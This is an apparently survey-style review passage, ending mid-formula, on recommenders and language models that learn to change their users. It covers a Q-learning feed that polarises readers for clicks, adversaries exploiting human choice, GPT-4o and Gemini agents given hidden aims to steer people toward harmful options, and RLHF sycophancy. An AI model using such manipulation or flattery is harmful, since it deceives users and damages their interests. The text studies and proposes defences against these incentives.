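If engineers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning algorithms start changing their users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm causes. A news feed can cause such a shift by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or by altering the interests of those who stay. These shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

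An incentive to cause a shift can be present but *hidden*, meaning that the system behaves as if it were absent. Training that rewards only the immediate result ought to hide it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a system repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
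|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, much as the toy feed lost four minutes by starting a long series and earned them back later. A system trained only on the current reward should therefore defect every time, and with ordinary training it did. But it often learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

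None of the copies had been trained to look ahead. But a copy that cooperates in this round probably cooperated in the previous one too, so it tends to have a higher score when selection takes place, and cooperation spreads. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each state. A system that mostly repeats its previous action will mostly get 0 when it cooperates and −½ when it defects. In three out of five runs, a Q-learning system that gave no weight to the future kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

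This is a problem for the proposal to prevent manipulation by keeping horizons short. A company that tests several versions of a short-horizon feed and keeps the one with the best figures might unintentionally reintroduce a long horizon.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where population-based training made recommenders more accurate but also made readers' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The additional drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one fails. They stress that they built drift into the simulation, in which readers always became more interested in whatever topic the feed put at the top. Their finding is that selection increased this drift. Their remedy, context swapping, moves recommenders between separate copies of the audience so that none benefits from the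 changes it has made. It worked in the game but not on the news site.

### Profiling, polarising and satisfying

Kasirzadeh and Evans asked what a recommender would learn if it planned ahead, as systems trained by reinforcement learning are meant to. Their simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to one reader, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. The five readers start with different chances of clicking:

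| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The feed's only information about a reader is how many articles from each source it has shown them and how many of those they clicked on. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing reader multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Left-wing articles likewise make right-wing readers more likely to click on right-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

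If the factor is always 1.1, a feed that showed the strong-left reader only left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. A feed that began with seven right-wing articles would get about 18. Those seven would bring only 0.7 clicks on average, but they would raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the ceiling of 0.75, so the remaining 23 recommendations would bring 23 × 0.75 = 17.25.

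Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their feed by Q-learning, and it learned a strategy of this kind. With a left-wing reader, it spends most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, and her response reveals which way she leans. During the second quarter it mainly shows her right-wing articles, although she rarely clicks on them. For the second half it mainly shows her left-wing articles, which she is now much more likely to read. It does the opposite with right-wing readers. The same three phases appeared with four readers whose profiles were not in the training data, including one on the extreme left, and each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system.

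The system mostly showed the centrist what she already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that it had learned where its recommendations did and didn't have an effect. The polarisation rule applies only to readers who lean left or right, so the system had nothing to gain by trying to polarise a centrist, and its behaviour towards her is not a sign of restraint.

They also compared the trained feed with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then always uses the source with the best record so far. The two earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept leading to the polarising strategy even though a much less harmful one was nearly as good. The learning method may explain why training did so. They chose simple Q-learning over the neural-network version common in industry because it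 provably converges towards the best policy, so it will settle on tampering even if the advantage is tiny. A less precise method might stop at the milder strategy. The alternative is also a little more harmful than the comparison suggests. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it polarises readers to some extent by accident, since ten random recommendations will include about three from the opposing side.

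Kasirzadeh and Evans called for further studies with neural networks, longer sessions and more realistic readers. Some later work trains neural networks specifically to change opinions. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* trains one to steer the opinions of simulated users to a chosen target, while a thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), rewards simulated recommenders for shifting political opinions. Such experiments can show that recommenders can learn to steer opinions when trained to do so, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans claimed that steering can emerge from a reward for clicks alone.

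### Predicting how a new feed would change people

The closest thing to an independent replication with neural networks comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They were mainly interested in prevention, and argue that before a company replaces its recommender, it should estimate how the new one would change people's preferences. This is difficult because platforms have no record of preferences, only of the lists they showed and the items people chose.

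Their method trains a neural network on such records. The network estimates a user's present preferences from her history, and a fixed formula, a version of logit choice, uses those preferences to predict what she will choose from the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit what people chose. The company can then test a new recommender on the model. The recommender produces a list, the model supplies a choice, both are added to the simulated history, and the cycle repeats. After many cycles, the company can see how the new recommender would change its users' preferences.

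Earlier simulations relied on hand-written rules for how preferences change, while this one learns them from data. It still has to assume a formula for how people choose, because otherwise many combinations of preferences and habits would explain the same clicks, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a slightly wrong formula, the estimates remained fairly accurate, and the error was detectable because the model predicted people's choices less well. But the formula allows for noise and not for present bias, so the network would probably infer from the late-night viewer's clicks that her preferences change at eleven.

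Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because checking it required knowing users' true preferences. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and nearly all users start close to 130°. They gradually adapt their tastes to what they expect to be offered, a rule based on an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users with tastes near 80° and 270° choose more consistently, so a feed can hold their interest more reliably. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users' tastes far from their starting point and concentrated them in one small region. A short-sighted recommender had a weaker version of the same effect. With random recommendations, users' tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

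A second research group, using neural networks and a different rule for how preferences change, also found that a recommender rewarded for engagement learns to change people's preferences. Here the recommender increases its reward by making people more consistent, which is nearly the opposite of exploiting their mistakes.

### Penalising the change

Carroll and colleagues name a few changes in preferences that they trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and penalise a recommender for departing from them, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change from the initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is the way a person's preferences would change with a random recommender, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Ideally they would have used the preferences of someone who could survey everything on offer and choose freely, but no data on such a person exist. They use the random recommender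 instead because it at least does not select content to serve a goal.

They measure the distance between actual and safe preferences by the appeal of the items that the person chooses:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t(u_t) - r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big].$$

Here $r_t(u)$ is how engaging the item chosen at step $t$ is to someone with preferences $u$, and $u_t$ stands for the preferences she has developed under the recommender. The distance is small if the same items would also have pleased the person she would otherwise have been. Subtracting a multiple of each distance from engagement, and rescaling, gives the penalised objective:

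$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\Big].$$

The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two safe shifts count. In the experiments all three terms count equally.

For example, conspiracy videos turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The penalty's effect depends heavily on the baseline, which is the state Bob would have been in without the system. If he would have stayed in his natural state, showing a video to the converted Bob scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, because only his current self likes it. Leaving the natural Bob alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the penalised system leaves him alone.

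But if the baseline is a recommender that picks between these two actions at random, it would show Bob the videos half the time, and from the second step on he would be a conspiracy theorist half the time. Against this baseline, showing a video to the converted Bob scores 100 − 100 + 0 = 0, while leaving the natural Bob alone scores 10 + 10 − 45 = −25. The first video still loses many points, but over 15 steps or more the penalised system scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. How neutral a random recommender is depends on its catalogue. In a large catalogue with few conspiracy videos, a random feed would seldom convert Bob, and the penalty would protect him.

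Carroll and colleagues first trained their recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with full knowledge of how those users' preferences change. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated histories:

| How engaging the chosen items are | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Short-sighted, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the user as she now is | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
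| To the user as she was at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| To the user as a random feed would have left her | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning gets the most engagement, but the items it leads people to choose would have been worth nothing to them at the start. With the penalty, the sum rises from 6.33 to 16.05 while engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree, since the loss is about 30% and leaves the penalised system with less engagement than even the short-sighted recommender.

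The penalised system was trained to maximise this same sum. Its high score shows that the training succeeded, and that engagement figures alone would have hidden the difference between the systems. The score is evidence that users are better off only if the three terms together measure what is good for them. Carroll and colleagues claim only that the sum is a better stand-in for value than any one of its parts.

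A real company would not know the true rules of preference change, so they repeated the training using only what their network had learned from past choices. They then scored the results with both the true rules and the network's own estimates:

| Trained on the learned model | Engagement, true rules | Sum, true rules | Sum, as the network estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
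| Penalised | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty works almost as well as before, and the network ranks the two systems correctly. Its score for the penalised system is nearly right, but its score for the unpenalised one is more than twice what it should be. A company could use the network to find out which of two feeds changes people less, but the scores might make a bad feed look tolerable.

On an established platform, earlier recommenders have already influenced the users, so it is unclear which preferences count as "initial". Carroll and colleagues propose a second model that uses people's later choices to infer the preferences they had when they joined. Without it, the penalty would preserve any changes the previous feed had made to their preferences.

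### Removing the motive

A penalty is meant to outweigh what the system gains from changing people, whereas Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the gain. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately acting on it. Political beliefs are an example, because designers could not write a reward for the right beliefs and many would think it wrong to try.

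Their *path-specific objective* scores an action $a$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big],$$

the total reward it would bring if the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would have after some default action $\bar a$. This is the substitution that defines a control incentive, turned from a diagnosis into a training method. Take the earlier choice between an inflammatory headline and a recipe. If readers' mood is delicate and the recipe is the default, the headline gets credit only for the 30% click rate it would have among calm readers. The recipe gets 40%, so the feed shows the recipe.

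Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent heading for a melting ice-cream. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so for the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every reward as if the person were still on the path. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

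They also made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. Sometimes it accidentally knocked the person into the river and then took the now-open short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, where a system adapts to changes in the delicate state but doesn't cause them for its own benefit. However, the objective would also give the agent no reason to pull the person out. A designer could simply penalise barging in a case this simple, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to specify.

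Farquhar and colleagues ran their recommender test on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, because winning readers through good service seems fair. To select the best recommenders, they counted the clicks readers would have made with their initial interests, with the interests a random feed would have given them, or with interests that had drifted by a small assumed amount. All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy.

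None of these methods stopped the drift. Even a completely random feed caused some, because these readers become more interested in anything they see. An accurate feed causes more, whatever its incentives, because it shows them the same topics more often. This also explains why context swapping failed. It slowed the drift at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and they then caused more drift than the others.

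The method is therefore safe only for states that undirected influence is unlikely to harm, which Farquhar and colleagues call stable. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling and rough handling. One bad outcome is enough to show that a state is not stable, but they know of no way to prove that it is. They think political views may be stable because people already hold them against pressure from many sides. But they also note that the articles a reader finds most interesting might happen to be the ones that would radicalise her, in which case a feed with no incentive to radicalise her would still do so.

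The penalty proposed by Carroll and colleagues would also be slow to respond to this. It depends on whether the chosen items would have appealed to the reader as she originally was, so it would start to apply only when she moved on to articles that would once have repelled her. Both remedies also depend on how a person would have changed without the system, which cannot be observed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the effects their objective requires without further assumptions. Designers have to calculate these effects in a simulation, so the protection depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

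Later work on AI agents uses the same criterion. The training method in *MONA* (2025) rewards each action only for its immediate result and for approval given at that step. Its theorem shows that the trained agent has no control incentive over any later state, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has one over all of them. Applied to a feed, this method would rule out shaping a reader's interests for later reward, though the recommender could still change them by accident.

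### Hand-written people and real records

In all of these simulations, the researchers themselves wrote the weakness that the recommender could exploit, and their rules conflict. Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's react against articles from the other political side. To strengthen left-wing readers' preferences, a recommender would therefore show them left-wing articles in the first simulation and right-wing articles in the second. Both reactions probably occur in real people, but a simulation cannot establish how often or how strongly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate would lead to actual manipulation, and that this need not happen in real settings.

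The results depend on people changing in some regular way and clicking more once changed. Under those conditions, standard learning methods can find the regularity and use it without being instructed to. This was not obvious beforehand, and the details of the learned strategies, such as sacrificing a quarter of a session to polarise someone, would have been hard to guess.

The simulated people are also simpler than the imperfect reasoners in the economic models. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) points out that a rise in clicks and browsing time may come from a better understanding of what people want or from a greater ability to exploit their bounded rationality. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated readers cannot help separate these explanations, because their reasoning is not modelled. They also do not resist the feed's influence, whereas *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*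 (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. It finds conditions under which such people prefer a platform with an adaptive policy to one with a fixed policy, even though they consume less on the adaptive one.

Models learned from real behaviour could replace the hand-written rules, and recommender engineers have begun to use them, though mainly to increase engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model of users and uses it to train recommenders. As a check, the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, and the model's predicted engagement changed accordingly. This shows that the model responds to a different history, but not that it can predict how recommendations would change a person. The paper describes the model as a useful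 source of rewards, not an oracle of human behaviour. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), algorithms that learn how preferences change make better recommendations, but the effect of those recommendations on preferences remains unclear.

Some deployed recommenders now also plan ahead, as the simulated ones do. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues wrote that most deployed recommenders optimised engagement only in the short term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has since deployed rewards for long-term engagement on several parts of its service, after online experiments in which the rewards improved engagement and retention. One of these rewards is for getting people to adopt uses beyond their established interests. That may be just what those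 people hoped for from Pinterest, but engagement and retention figures cannot show whether it is.

Testing for user tampering is harder on a real platform than in a simulation. As Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper on characterising manipulation, platforms keep their recommenders secret, and a company has little reason to publish proof of its own manipulation. Even good records may not show whether a feed changed its users. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the news categories that 698 users said they preferred with the ones they clicked on. For 77% of them, their most-clicked category was among their stated preferences, but on average only 23% of the categories on either list were on both. The feed may have drawn people away from what they wanted, but it is equally possible that they had never described their interests accurately or had not updated their profiles.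 The records contain each user's current profile but no dated changes to it, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

Experiments on live platforms have a further problem because the recommender learns from them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily showed people more of one kind of content. The system learned things about them from their responses that it could not have learned from its usual recommendations, and it went on to show them a different feed after the intervention ended. Someone who reads more about politics a month after such an experiment may have become more interested in it, or may always have been interested and only now be getting the articles. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to offer the same selection of articles to people who had and had not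 been through the intervention, and compare what they chose.

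## Experiments in which AI systems try to steer people

Experiments with human participants avoid the main problem with simulations, which is that researchers build in the weakness that the system then finds. They can also test whether a system steers people better if it represents the flaws in their reasoning, as many of the models predict. Most of these experiments measure only a change in belief or choice. To show manipulation rather than mere influence, they would also need to measure whether the system exploited a bias and whether people ended up worse off.

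### Training against a model of human choice

In the closest test of the formal idea, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained one neural network to predict people's choices and another to exploit those predictions. The first, called the learner model, takes a person's past choices and rewards and gives the probability of each possible next choice. It learns how people choose from data, without a formula for any particular bias. The researchers trained the second network, the adversary, against the learner model by reinforcement learning, because training it on people would have taken far too long. In most of the final experiments, the learner model tracked each real player's choices and gave the adversary a running summary of what the player had learned so far.

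In one game, 157 people on Amazon's online labour market repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face worth one cent when a choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and it aimed to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

The adversary could meet this constraint because a reward counted against the budget even if nobody collected it. If it saves the other square's 25 rewards for moments when the player has only a 20% chance of choosing that square, she will find about five of them. The adversary learned to do this and to use players' habits. If a player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after she had left it.

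People chose the target 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards, rather than with a group that received rewards at random. The learner model had chosen the target 76% of the time against the adversary, so it imitated the players well but imperfectly.

The best evidence that an adversary needs a model of the right kind of learner comes from swapping adversaries. An adversary trained against Q-learning programs steered them to the target 73% of the time, but it steered the learner model trained on human behavior there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained against that human model steered the Q-learning programs to the target 55% of the time. This comparison used only simulated people.

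It is less clear that the adversary exploited a bias. The target did pay more often when players chose it, so preferring it was sensible for anyone who assumed that her own behaviour did not affect the payments. Like the customer in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the players lacked a correct belief about what the system was doing. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the learner model implicitly contains something like the familiar cognitive biases, but they leave the connection to later research.

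Another of their games gives clearer evidence of a human limitation, because its rules define what counts as an error and nobody has to decide what the players really wanted. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about how any individual was doing. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors, but spread them out so that players would not become alert. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who faced a random order. However, players were not penalised for errors, and the analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more.

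In the last game, which was about trust, a player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to repay. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more from its 209 players than an adversary that repaid at random. Like Gorin's would-be liar, it gave people a good reason to trust it only because doing so was effective.

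Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal. If a player invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, leaving both with 20. In a test with 155 players, the gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments. The same model of human behavior can therefore be used for a fair aim or a selfish one, so manipulation can't be defined by the model's accuracy alone.

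### A hand-written rule that worked as well

A system may not need a neural network to represent a human weakness. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game with two squares and launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than general psychological principles do. Each entry had to assign 25 rewards to each side over 100 choices.

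*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on the idea that people like regularity. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that players kept discovering a new pattern. If a player tried the other side, the pattern stopped until she returned to the target. The algorithm placed most of the other side's rewards in trials when she was unlikely to choose that side, or in the final trials. The 262 players who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, though the two were never tested on the same group of players.

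Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their regularity rule beat every other entry, but the organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the approach based on mathematical models was the most successful. The competition had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for algorithms that reacted to the player. The regularity rule was in the reactive track, and the best fixed schedule did roughly five percentage points worse. Both findings can be true if the organisers' conclusion is about fixed schedules. A reactive system can correct for its designer's mistakes about people, so it may work with a cruder model of them.

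Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also measured how the steering affected players' rewards. Players earned about 25 rewards on average, about the same as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, while the rest earned 24.6. Whether the rule harmed its players depends on the baseline, as in the economic models, because players facing the other entries earned at least three rewards more. Three rewards are worth three cents, and the study does not establish whether people valued the regularity itself, the ability to predict rewards or a feeling of control.

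### Advice with a hidden aim

In conversation, an AI system can use far more than the timing of rewards to steer people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people sought advice from an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some were choosing a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others were deciding how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten turns.

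A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option. A third agent had the same instructions plus a list of psychological strategies, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim only | Hidden aim and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
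| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral agent, which would still leave a large gap.)

The list of strategies made almost no difference to these choices. With the list, people's ratings changed more for the purchases but less for the emotional problems. Both manipulative agents knew the person's personality traits and were instructed to reason about her beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, so the experiment tested whether a list of tactics adds anything to a system that already has a model of the person. GPT-4o's training data presumably also included most of these tactics. Testing the prediction that representing human weaknesses helps would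 require an agent with the same hidden aim and no information about the person.

The experiment comes closer than most to measuring harm, because only the good purchase met the needs and budget stated in a written request. One harmful option was cheap at first but carried subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget. Such an offer should attract someone with present bias, but people may also have chosen it because the agent misdescribed it, and the study cannot separate these explanations. For the emotional problems, Sabour and colleagues used a standard from psychological research on coping, and that standard is easier to dispute. All the problems were hypothetical, so participants were judging what would suit an imagined person and lost nothing if they were wrong.

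Measuring how much people lose through a bias also requires comparing people who have the bias with people who don't. Sabour and colleagues began to do this by checking which traits were associated with harmful choices. Lower self-esteem was associated with harmful purchasing choices, but several of the other associations they report were too weak to rule out chance. Even a strong association would not have shown that the agent succeeded by exploiting low self-esteem.

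Most people rated the manipulative agents as helpful. Among those who discussed purchases with the agent that had only a hidden aim, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The figure was 29% for the agent that also had a list of strategies, so the tactics may have made the ulterior motive easier to notice.

### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

Sabour and colleagues compared manipulation with neutral advice. A much larger study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, compared a model told to manipulate with one told only to argue for one side. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that also favoured one side.

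One version of the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The other had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people or invent facts, but no instruction to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second version's.

The difference in results was much smaller. Among people who began on the opposite side, these proportions changed sides:

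| Subject | One-sided cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policies and investments, both versions beat the cards, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The instruction to manipulate clearly changed more minds only for supplements. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics were the reason.

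In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Counting tactics is also difficult. A language model did the counting, and its labels matched human judgements on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to be hard.

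The study tested actions as well as opinions. About 52% of people who had read investment cards staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of those who had talked to the two versions of the model. More people agreed to sign a petition after a policy conversation, but donations did not reliably increase. For supplements, neither version increased people's willingness to act.

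These results do not show that anyone was worse off. The supplements and funds were fictitious, and each pair involved a real trade-off, such as faster sleep against a groggy morning. Someone who changed her mind may have chosen the option that suited her better. The study also did not measure how susceptible each person was to fear, guilt or social pressure, so the tactics are only indirect evidence of exploiting a bias. Rates of change differed in nearly all the comparisons between India and the other two countries, which suggests that a human model fitted in one country may not work as well in another.

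### Facts, personal details and a learned model of the listener

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes conversations with AI persuasive, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

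A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. One instructed to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Two methods from psychology, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their personal experiences, moved opinions less than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

Personalisation added only 0.43 points. The models could use a person's initial opinion and her explanation of it, and some versions also used details such as age and party. The small gain fits poorly with theories in which a system benefits from finding each individual's weaknesses, but the models had no measurements of how each person misreads evidence.

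Another part of the study used a method closer to Dezfouli and colleagues' and found larger effects. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models, and raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The system selected one reply at a time, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary planned a sequence. The result still shows that a learned model of how people in general respond can make a system more persuasive, even when facts about the individual add little.

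The predictor seems to have learned, in part, to favor replies with more facts. With the openly available models, selecting replies this way added about one checkable claim per conversation. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

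Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so what looks like rational persuasion may rest partly on false claims. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and hardly anyone could check 25 claims in that time. A system that persuades by making more claims than people can check may be exploiting their limited attention. Researchers could test this by giving some people the time and means to check the claims and seeing whether the effect shrinks. Without such a comparison, it is equally possible that people reasoned well from claims they had no particular reason to doubt. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, misrepresenting information can count as manipulation in either case.

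The experiments did not measure whether people's new opinions were bad for them, and it is hard to say how one would measure that. The effects partly lasted, with 36% to 42% of the original change remaining a month after people talked to GPT-4o. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports the suspicion that formal models of a single message underestimate what a sender can do over many turns.

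Later experiments have extended the comparison to actions and to human persuaders. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses real British petitions and compares persuasive conversations with conversations about neutral topics such as recycling. It analyses a petition's existing supporters separately from everyone else, which is useful for judging manipulation because persuading a supporter to sign may only help her act on a view she already holds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares four companies' chatbots with a human advocate on immigration. The advocate appears in a 30-to-60-second video, while a chat can last more than eight minutes, so the comparison cannot separate the persuader's skill from the extra time and the chance to reply.

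### Revealing the aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* varies what people know about the AI system, whereas most of these experiments vary what the system does. Its 488 participants sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained which hidden incentive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of participants who saw no warnings.

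The experiment bears directly on the hidden-influence account of manipulation because it varies people's beliefs about what the system is doing. Its results also give some reason to be more hopeful about disclosure than Acemoglu and colleagues were. Interviews about an early version showed that people paid less attention to the warnings when the manipulation was already obvious, so the researchers made the model's tactics subtler for the main experiment.

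People may have resisted partly because the interface interrupted them and told them that the adviser might be manipulative, which could make anyone cautious, and not only because they understood the tactics. People who saw the warnings rated the advice as less actionable and the model as less reliable. That was appropriate here, but no group received the same warnings about an honest adviser. Such a group would show whether the interface helps people distinguish manipulation from good advice or makes them distrust both.

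## Language models trained on human approval

A recommender picks from a catalogue of existing items, while a language model writes its own replies. There are too many possible replies to list a reward for each one, as the table for Bob does for the conspiracy videos. A reply can also change a person's beliefs by asserting something, so a human model that contains only tastes would leave out much of this influence. The random recommender, the baseline in several simulations, has no useful counterpart because random sentences would be nonsense. Researchers have instead compared a chatbot with the same language model before it was trained on feedback, or with an imagined chatbot that reports facts impartially.

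The reward also differs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also train on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which cost almost nothing to collect.

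Both methods resemble the objective that Carroll and colleagues call final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them, much as Bob would rate the videos after his conversion. The resemblance is looser with paid raters, since the person who rates the reply does not live with its consequences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a model trained on their ratings can adapt to each of them.

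### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes it worse. In their idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)},$$

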